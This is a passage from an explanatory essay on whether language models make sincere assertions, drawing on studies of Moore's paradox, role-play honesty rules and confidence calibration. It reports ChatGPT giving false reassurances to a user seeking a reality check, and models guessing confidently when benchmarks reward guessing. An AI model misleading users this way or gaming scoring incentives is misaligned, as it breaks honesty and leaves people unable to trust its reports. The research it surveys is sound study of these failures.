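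Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, it has the form

logit P(act) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). The ratio of a to b fixes how high z must be before acting becomes the likelier choice, and b, which has to be positive, fixes how sharply the choice changes around that point. Since all the answers to a case share one z, the model predicts badly if the answers don't hang together.

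Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their threshold of certainty for acting was often higher when the decision was presented as a bet. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

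These results weaken the claim that nothing consistent lies behind a chatbot's answers, although Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that z is a belief. In a further test with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability after each one. The line of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So if z is a belief, it seems to belong partly to the trained model and partly to the particular conversation.

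However, all of the questions were direct requests for a judgement. A model playing a paranoid villager might give equally consistent answers, based on a value of z that it would abandon as soon as the game ended. Consistency across questions therefore can't show whether the model is stating its own view or staying in character.

### Sincere and performative assertions

Developers have to write rules about honesty before philosophers agree on whether a model can assert. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, and its honesty norms govern sincere assertions. Under these norms, Claude is not lying when it brainstorms, argues an assigned side, writes a persuasive essay or plays a part in a role-play that the user has set up. The same applies when it answers within a framework that is clear from the context, such as when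 it explains what a religious teaching means to believers. An earlier version of the text defined a sincere assertion as a genuine first-person claim that something is true, and a performative assertion as one that both parties know does not directly express Claude's own views.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, treated role-play differently in 2025. It told the assistant not to lie by default, but allowed users, though not developers, to override this by asking for role-play or even consensual lies. Anthropic's approach places a pirate's false line outside the honesty rule, just as Murdoch's sentences fall outside Searle's rules for assertion, whereas OpenAI's applies the rule but lets the user waive it. The result is the same in most conversations, but OpenAI's version makes explicit who can start the fiction.

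Under both approaches, ChatGPT's reassurances to the Canadian man who kept asking it for a reality check clearly count as sincere. He had not set up a game and didn't know that he might be in one, so the usual standards of honesty applied, even if the model produced the reassurances by continuing a scene. Classifying a sentence under these rules therefore doesn't require deciding whether a model has beliefs or intentions. But a model can follow the rules only if it can tell which kind of situation it is in.

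### Judging what another speaker may say

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models take a speaker's act into account when they judge her words. They used eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model judged whether sentences that a speaker called Robin had said sincerely made sense. The sentences were based on 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed." In one version Robin added "but that's okay", in another "but it isn't", and in the Moorean version "but I don't believe that".

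Taken together, the models accepted the ordinary sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Claude Haiku 5.5 departed from this order when it reasoned before answering. Rewording the second half of the Moorean sentence, or putting other material between the halves, generally didn't make the models accept it more often, so they were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

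Zheng and colleagues then moved the sentence into the classroom scene, in which Robin reads a line from her worksheet and adds a comment of her own. They also tried an ordinary sentence there and a Moorean one whose first half is not on the worksheet: "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." If the classroom setting made the models more tolerant in general, their acceptance of all three kinds of sentence should have risen.

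| What Robin says in the classroom | Change in acceptance with reasoning (percentage points) | Change without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence whose first half she reads aloud | +53 | +40 |
| Ordinary sentence | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean sentence whose first half is her own | −4 | +10 |

Most of the gain went to the sentence that Robin reads aloud, so most of the models respond to the difference between reading and asserting. This is good evidence that they can recognise force in another speaker when the words stay the same. The scene makes this easy, since it includes an explicit statement that Robin's task is to read from a worksheet. It also tests how models interpret Robin, and a model could interpret Robin perfectly without marking any difference between its own assertions and its own fiction.

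### Four speakers and a skywalk

A model might give the right verdict on Robin because it infers what she knows and is doing, or because its training data included discussions of Moore's paradox. To distinguish these explanations, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of conversation in which a listener interprets a sentence by considering the situations in which a speaker would choose to say it. They first worked out how an ideal listener should treat four situations, using sentences such as "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is."

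| Robin's situation | Is the sentence literally true? | Can she sensibly say it? |
|---|---|---|
| The skywalk is safe. Her evidence shows this and she believes it. | No | No |
| The skywalk is safe. She has no evidence and no view. | Yes | No |
| The skywalk is safe and her evidence shows this, but a feeling makes her believe it is unsafe. | Yes | Yes |
| The skywalk is unsafe and she knows it, but she is reading out a line that says it is safe. | No | Yes |

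A listener who judged only by literal truth would get two of the four cases right. He would wrongly accept the sentence from the Robin who has no view, which is Moore's classic absurd case, and wrongly reject it from the Robin who is reading aloud. To get all four right, he has to consider what each act permits. Reading aloud permits whatever is on the page. For assertion, Zheng and colleagues compared a rule that permits only what a speaker's evidence justifies with a rule that permits only what she believes. The rules differ on the Robin who, much like Lackey's creationist teacher, has good evidence for what she says but doesn't believe it, in her case because of nerves. The evidence rule, which the table follows, permits her to say that the skywalk is safe, and the belief rule does not.

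The framework also assumes that speakers prefer sentences that narrow down the possibilities. The probability that Robin chooses an utterance u in situation s is

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / n(u)

where A(s, u) is 1 if the rules for her act permit u and 0 if they don't, and n(u) is the number of situations in which u is literally true. When Robin reads aloud, she may say "The skywalk is safe", which is true in three of the four situations, or the full Moorean sentence, which is true in two. The weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the plain sentence with probability 0.4 and the Moorean one with probability 0.6. In the second situation both rules for assertion set A to 0 for the Moorean sentence, and a listener who reasons from this speaker will never trace the sentence back to a Robin with no view.

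To test whether the models reason this way, Zheng and colleagues expanded the list to 12 situations, including one where Robin teases a friend and one where she misspeaks. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in each situation. Separately, they told the model what Robin had said and asked how likely each situation was. If the model interprets Robin by working out what she would say in each situation, the two sets of answers should match.

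Most models did not behave the same way as speakers and as listeners. As speakers, they mostly followed the belief rule. In the third situation, nearly all of them would have Robin say that the skywalk is not safe, against her own evidence, and most of the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models ruled out the Moorean sentence there. Yet when the same models heard the Moorean sentence, they considered that situation a likely source of it. Zheng and colleagues took the situations in which a model would never have used the sentence as a speaker, and counted how often it still allowed them as a listener. Depending on the model family, this happened in 2 to 34 per cent of those situations without reasoning and in 27 to 58 per cent with reasoning.

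The models' written reasoning suggests that they were often applying a rule instead. With no context, in 70 per cent of the reasoning traces they rejected the sentence by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox itself or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned the rule in every trace, and in about half of them it rejected the sentence on that basis even though the context made it acceptable. None of the traces contained reasoning from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she may assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

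That conclusion may be a little strong. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer. A sensible listener also allows for speakers who follow a different rule from her own, and most of the mismatches occur where the belief rule and the evidence rule give different answers, which are cases philosophers disagree about too. The study did not give the speaker and listener test to people, so it is unclear how closely their judgements as listeners would match their own choices as speakers. Still, it is hard to see why reasoning would make the mismatch worse if the models were using it to think about the speaker.

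### Telling a belief from a fact

If a user writes "I believe that London is the capital of France" and does believe it, her report of her belief is true even though the belief is false. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can distinguish such a report from the claim it contains. In one kind of question, the user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

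The 15 models tested in *Belief in the Machine* scored 80.7 per cent on questions about someone else's belief and 54.4 per cent on first-person ones, according to the study's public leaderboard. They also had no firm grasp of the fact that a person can believe something false but can't know it.

Suzgun and colleagues published an enlarged version in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, which tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. On false beliefs in the first person, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 98.2 per cent to 64.4 per cent, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's dropped from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Ignorance of the facts can't explain this, because, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, the newest models in the study could tell true statements from false ones more than 90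 per cent of the time.

A plausible explanation is that the models answered a different question. "I believe the shop closes at six" is usually a cautious claim about the shop, and a helpful listener who knows that it closes at five will say so. An assistant trained to correct mistakes may treat every "I believe" this way, even when the user is asking what she believes. That would still be a failure to recognise what the speaker is doing, but a narrower one than lacking a concept of belief. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models in use in late 2026.

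### When phrasing changes what a model accepts

If models were sensitive to force, a false claim should influence them more when someone asserts it than when someone merely supposes it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,458 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, and expressed each one in 19 ways. Their versions included a plain statement, a supposition ("Suppose London is the capital of France"), a command to remember the claim, an appeal to Wikipedia, hearsay and sarcasm. After each version, they asked 18 small and medium-sized open models whether London is the capital of France and whether Paris is. They counted only facts that a model got right without the misleading sentence, and calculated

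context-following rate = answers that fit the false claim / (answers that fit the false claim + answers that fit the truth)

Across the models, commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority were reliably more persuasive than chance would predict, and claims containing "might" were reliably less persuasive than chance. The models therefore responded to signs that a speaker was unsure, which fits with how well a judging model can score common hedges. But Du and colleagues don't report a reliable effect in either direction for suppositions or counterfactuals, even though someone who says "suppose" isn't claiming anything.

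Instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained as assistants, mostly followed the false claims less often than the corresponding base models. This would be expected if a base model simply continues a text in which London is the capital of France. There were exceptions, notably Qwen3-8B, whose assistant version followed the claims more often. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models also followed false claims less often overall. But for the group of phrasings that includes suppositions and commands, the largest models followed the claims about as often as the medium-sized ones.

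The scoring makes these results difficult to interpret for suppositions. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is London the capital of France?", "yes" is a reasonable answer within the supposition, but the study counts it as accepting a falsehood. A model that deliberately answered within the supposition would get the same score as one that had lost track of the real capital. Telling the model to drop the supposition and then asking again would distinguish the two cases.

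## What a model's probabilities are calibrated to

A model asked "Suppose London is the capital of France. Is London the capital of France?" might give "yes" a probability of 0.95. That could be about right as a forecast of the next word, but it doesn't mean the model is 95 per cent sure that London is the capital of France. A probability that is a good guide to one thing can be useless for another, so the claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete until someone specifies what its probabilities should match.

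### Scoring ten answers

The statistician Philip Dawid defined calibration in 1982 with the example of a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if, for every probability she announces, it rains on that share of the days on which she announces it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, state the same condition for a model's answers:

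P(answer is correct | confidence = q) = q

So about 80 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Suppose a model answers ten questions, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.40 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group b weighted by its share of the N answers:

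ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Real confidences take many different values, so researchers sort them into bins, and each bin needs many answers. With only five answers at 0.9 confidence, the share correct can be 0.8 or 1 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a gap.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

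Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. The ten answers add up to 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225. For both measures, lower is better.

Suppose the model had instead given all ten answers a confidence of 0.6. Six of them are right, so its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help a reader find the four wrong ones. The Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before, because it also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Keeping the two groups and relabelling them 0.8 and 0.4 gives the best result, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.20.

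Wang and Zhang treat this ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones as a distinct property. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.71 for the table and 0.5 for the model that always reports 0.6. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration.

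A model can have a low calibration error without being accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model would have no calibration error if it answered every question wrongly and reported zero confidence each time.

### Words, answers and truth

A language model directly computes only the probability that particular words come next. People who ask it questions usually want the probability that its answer is true. Researchers often measure a third probability, that the model would give the same answer if asked again from scratch. Most scores for hedging use this third probability as the model's intrinsic confidence.

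A story might be set in a village where everyone believes that the moon is made of cheese. A girl asks her grandmother about it, and the reply begins, "Why, child, the moon is made of". A good model will give "cheese" a probability close to 1, and would give the same answer in nearly every new sample. This is a good prediction of the text, as in the fantasy where magnets work backwards, although the content is false.

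The three probabilities can come apart in other ways too:

| What the model writes | These words come next | The answer recurs | The answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grandmother's "cheese" | near 1 | near 1 | near 0 |
| A long sentence naming Paris as the capital of France | low | near 1 | near 1 |
| A one-word answer that repeats a common mistake | high | high | near 0 |
| The birthday of an obscure person | low | low | low |

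The sentence about Paris has a low probability because many other sentences say the same thing. Even if each of its ten tokens had a probability of 0.8, the whole sentence would have a probability of only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

Good prediction can also produce overconfident prose. A newspaper columnist might begin every forecast with "Without doubt" and be right six times in ten. A model that has learned her habits will give "Without doubt" a high probability at the start of her forecasts, where "Perhaps" would be a worse prediction. The model may also have learned that she is unreliable, which would help it predict letters from readers who correct her, but an accurate prediction of her own sentences would still sound certain.

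*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an online essay, describes a failure in the other direction. The author's brother writes emails that weigh options and quantify uncertainty. He gave Claude some examples to copy, and it summarised his style and generated sample emails that just stated things confidently. So overconfident text can come from an accurate imitation of an overconfident writer or from a poor imitation of a careful one.

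The essay argues that base models are very good statistical models of text and that much of what they learn is real information about the world. But it is hard to know what a given output is a sample of. If someone asks ChatGPT for a news article from 2030, the result may be an extrapolation from real news, a collection of science fiction tropes, or whatever training has taught the model to offer as plausible. The essay proposes labeling training texts with their type, date and author, so that a user could explicitly ask for news. This would make it clearer what the output is a sample of, though a model that predicted news perfectly would still reproduce journalists' mistakes.

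### Asking again, and asking whether it is true

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of an answer's exact words. Long answers come out as improbable, so researchers often use the average log probability of the tokens instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but admit that it has little theoretical justification.

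One can get closer to truth by asking the model about its own answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a method for this called P(True). As Farquhar and colleagues apply it, the model first generates several answers to a question. The next prompt contains the whole list, followed by the model's most probable answer and the options "(a) True" and "(b) False" for that answer. The score is the probability the model assigns to "a". The prompt can also include up to 20 solved examples, which improve the results.

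P(True) is still a next-token probability, but the token is now a verdict on an answer. It will reflect whether the answer is true only if the model has learned to predict the correct verdict and uses "True" to mean true of the real world. After the story about the cheese moon, a model might reasonably use "True" to mean true in the village.

Farquhar and colleagues measure how far a model's answers vary in meaning, using a quantity they call semantic entropy. It takes three steps.

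1. The experimenters ask the model the same question several times, ten in the main experiments, and record the probability of each answer.
2. A language model sorts the answers into clusters with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are equivalent only as answers to a question about France's capital.
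3. The experimenters add up the probabilities within each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

When a developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of answers in each cluster can stand in for P(c). Suppose ten answers about a bridge's opening date include four for 1931, three for 1928 and three for 1934. The entropy is about 1.09. It would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Entropy can rank answers from safest to riskiest, but it can't be calibrated as it stands because it isn't a probability.

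Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. Entropy computed from the exact wording scored lower than semantic entropy, at 0.691, because it counts every rephrasing as a disagreement. The tests used small and medium-sized open models of the LLaMA 2 generation. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy could well be narrower for the models of 2026.

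Longer texts need more preparation, because a second biography of the same person may cover different parts of her life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted individual claims from biographies by GPT-4, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and resampled the answers. The clustering can also go wrong. When some answers gave 1 October 1998 as the launch date of a broadcaster's digital service and others gave only the year, the method put them in different clusters and treated the model as uncertain.

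Semantic entropy detects false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training text.

Repetition can also have causes unrelated to knowledge. *Taking LLMs Seriously* reports that Claude kept returning the same five story ideas, even after changes to the prompt, and that AI-written fiction is full of characters called Elara. The author suspects that post-training causes this narrowing because it favours whatever scores slightly better. A heroine's name may therefore recur in nearly every sample even though no name is the correct one. If the same narrowing affects factual answers, low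 entropy is weaker evidence of knowledge.

### Before and after post-training

There is a mathematical reason to expect base models to be calibrated to text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an OpenAI paper, consider the set T of texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability. They compare the share of T in the model's own output, p̂(T), with its share in real text, p(T):

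δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

Suppose these texts make up 60 per cent of the model's output but only 50 per cent of real text. Training penalises a model for giving real text a low probability, so the model could reduce its penalty by scaling down the probability of everything in T. If training has already made simple improvements of this kind, δ should be close to zero. This is a weak form of calibration, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also satisfy it.

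The result applies to truth only because Kalai and colleagues assume, for their proofs, that the training text contains no errors. Under that assumption, matching the text also means matching valid statements. Real training text contains novels, lies and mistakes, and a model calibrated to it will reproduce them about as often as they occur in it.

A model trained on error-free text would still make errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones that its training text leaves out. A model calibrated to text still produces a date wherever a text would give one. The number of facts that appear exactly once gives an estimate of how many are missing. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

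An assistant can avoid such errors. A program could look up answers in a database and otherwise print "I don't know". It would never give a false birthday, but δ would be large because its output would differ greatly from ordinary text. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues conclude that assistants should be "poorly calibrated", meaning calibration to text. A model can stop imitating its training text and still report confidences that match how often it is right.

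OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report contained the best-known early evidence on how post-training affects calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched how often each letter was correct. After reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly scored outputs more likely, the match was much worse.

Multiple choice is also the format in which calibration to text comes closest to calibration to truth. Each answer is a single letter, so the probability of that letter as the next token is also the probability that the text gives that answer. In text that looks like an exam with its answer key, the correct letter usually comes next. A base model could therefore be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and still be badly calibrated about claims in ordinary prose.

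Reinforcement learning can break this connection even if the model loses no knowledge. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. A model that chooses answers in those proportions will be right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while one that always chooses A will be right with probability 0.7. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 1, so it no longer estimates the chance that A is right, which is still 0.7.

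The GPT-4 result covers one model, and developers have changed their training methods considerably since then. But the problem has persisted. Damani, Puri and colleagues write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that training reasoning models with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens their calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subjects. To correct this, they add a Brier score to the reward.

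### Exams that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues also blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine used this scoring, and the other gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

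A model can guess even when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their solution is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then

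p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 per cent it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives this penalty as 2, a slip that the 2026 article corrects; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

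No single threshold suits every question, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing one. The model reports a confidence p with each answer, and software withholds the answer if p is below t. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives, up to a constant and a change of scale,

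y − (p − y)²

where y is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the answer's contribution to the Brier score. So an honest probability is the best report for a model that doesn't know how costly its errors will be.

Which of two OpenAI models ranks higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on how wrong answers are graded. o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 per hundred questions against −56 for o4-mini, though a model that never answered would beat both with zero.

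When GPT-5-mini was told that abstaining would earn nothing, it declined only 1.5 per cent of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8 per cent. By subtraction, about 9 per cent of its additional answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it had given without the instruction. The model had therefore mostly been withholding the guesses that were most likely to be wrong.

This is a small but clear case of a frame changing what a model puts forward. When an exam rewards guessing, everyone understands an answer as a best guess, and GPT-5-mini adjusted to that frame. But the instructions stated the frame explicitly, which ordinary users seldom do. Kalai and colleagues concede this and add that, for the same reason, tests without stated penalties are closer to normal use.

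The incentive clearly exists, but how much of the problem it explains is uncertain. Developers choose training methods partly by their benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues show that one method of reducing errors would lower those scores. They don't show that a developer ever rejected a method for this reason. They also exempt fiction, where the user may have asked for a confident falsehood. A grader who subtracts points for false statements must therefore already know which statements the model is presenting as true.

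### Calibration in 2026

In the same article, Kalai and colleagues report testing four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. They first asked the questions without mentioning grading. They then tried a check in which each model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions below are approximate because they are derived from the published scores.

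| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the questions, while the others answered nearly everything. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate by a wide margin, but it almost never abstained, so more than a quarter of all its replies were false. The comparison isn't strict, because each model ran on its default settings. All four developers have since released newer models.

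Stating the grading rules did not remove the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, in amounts equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points per error. At the two higher penalties, all four models had negative scores without the check. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent, but a negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's answers were right. Either the models' confidence was too high or they answered when it was below the threshold.

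On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, models state their confidence directly. In mid-2025 most of the models on its leaderboard had calibration errors above 70 per cent and accuracies below 30 per cent. Models could get such results only by being very confident in answers that were usually wrong. The questions are deliberately very hard, so these figures probably exaggerate how badly calibrated the same models were on everyday questions. The figures are also more than a year old.

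There is still no standard way to estimate a model's confidence from its text alone. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods for doing this on four models and four sets of questions, and no method was best in every case. Methods that compare several candidate answers or combine different kinds of evidence generally did well.

The check on SimpleQA shows that repeated sampling carries useful information. Using only each model's own answers, it cut wrong answers by about two thirds for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, so the models could have avoided many of their errors without knowing more facts. But among the answers that a model gave twice and judged consistent, between 13 per cent (Gemini 3 Pro) and 37 per cent (Claude Opus 4.5) were still wrong.

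## How a stated confidence is produced inside the model

Models reported their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam as text, and a model predicts the tokens in "Confidence: 90" just as it predicts any others. People in its training text say they are 90 per cent sure for many reasons, so the number could come from an assessment of the answer, or it could just be a plausible thing to write after an answer. To find out which, researchers have intervened on models' activations while the models rated their own answers.

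### Worked out on request or stored with the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, describe two ways a model could arrive at a confidence rating. It might assess its confidence only when someone asks for a rating, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it finishes writing it, store the result in its activations, and retrieve that result when asked.

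An experiment can distinguish whether a model computes its confidence before being asked for it or only afterward, because each token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In the study, the prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, a list of confidence classes such as "Almost certain", and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The model then gave its rating. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request, so if the activations there already carry a confidence level, the model must have computed it before being asked for it.

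Kumaran and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open model with about 60 layers from their employer, Google DeepMind. They first steered the model by shifting its activations, one token position at a time, along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence answers. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. The confidence signal therefore seems to form at the line break and reach the colon later.

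They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Using only answers that the model had rated highly, they replaced the activations at the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the model had answered. The model's rating fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly recovered the rating, but restoring them one token later had no effect.

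The activations at the line break might still encode only the answer, not the model's confidence in it. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues moved these activations from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings caused some disruption but no such shift.

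Finally, they traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism that passes information from one token's activations to another's. They used a shorter prompt for this, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers where the effect peaked |
|---|---|---|
| From the question and answer to the final colon | about 10% | no clear effect |
| From the line break to the final colon | about 21% | 30–36 |
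| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22–28 |

Blocking an irrelevant token also changed about 10 per cent of the ratings, so the first row shows no real effect. When the model writes the number, it takes hardly any information directly from the question or the answer. It uses information that it computed from the answer several layers earlier and stored at the line break. With the longer prompt, cutting the link between the line break and the colon made no difference, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

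The evidence for storage is strong for short factual answers, because several interventions implicate the same token and the same order of events. The pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, because the written reasoning also carried confidence information. Kumaran and colleagues therefore treat storage as the main way the model produces a rating, but not the only one.

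### What the stored signal contains

The stored signal seems to contain more than the probability of the answer's tokens, which reflects how easy the words were to predict. Six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's ratings, whereas the activations at the line break accounted for 38 per cent. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, did not change the rating. The model seems to evaluate its answer after producing it. Neuroscientists call this kind of confidence second-order, and it would in principle allow a system to notice an error it has already made.

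Kumaran and colleagues describe this evaluation as sophisticated and richer than token probabilities, but Gemma's ratings did not predict correctness any better. They separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, while the average token probability, which the model produces anyway, reached 0.75.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, doubt that there is a usable stored signal. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. When it answered without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. When they made it reason for up to 500 tokens first, the AUROC rose to 0.80. More reasoning made the confidence more informative even on factual questions where it didn't improve accuracy. A second model could infer very similar confidences from the written reasoning alone. Podolak and Verma conclude that the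 model has no hidden estimate to report, and that it can state a useful confidence only by writing out alternative answers, such as both London and Cambridge for Charles Babbage's birthplace.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An uninformative number shows that the model didn't express an estimate, but the model may still have had one, and Podolak and Verma did not examine activations. Without reasoning, the AUROC on the factual questions alone was 0.66, which is weak but better than chance. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) examined the activations of reasoning models and found that a probe beat the stated score on every measure, with the best results roughly 60 to 65 per cent of the way through the layers. The stated confidence of one Qwen model had a calibration error of 0.66 on SimpleQA. The reader experiment shows that the written alternatives are enough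 to produce a good confidence estimate. A model may well have both an internal estimate and the text to draw on, and rely more on the text when there is some.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Activations may contain a better estimate than the stated one. To study how the two are related, Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one linear probe for each in the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B.

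To measure accuracy, the researchers had a model attempt each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct attempts. One probe predicted that share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. To measure confidence, they asked the model how likely it was to solve the problem, telling it not to try, and a second probe predicted the number it gave. That number is a forecast, unlike Gemma's rating of a finished answer, so it can't draw on anything stored after an answer.

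Both probes worked. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55 per cent of the variation on new questions (R² = 0.55), and the confidence probe explained 85 per cent (R² = 0.85). But they used almost entirely different directions. The cosine similarity of their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

It is easy to read too much into this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is what one would see if the directions had nothing to do with each other. It also doesn't mean that the two quantities are uncorrelated. On a chart of people's heights and weights the axes are perpendicular, but taller people still tend to be heavier. In general, if w and v are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance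 matrix of the activations, the covariance of their readings is

wᵀ Σ v

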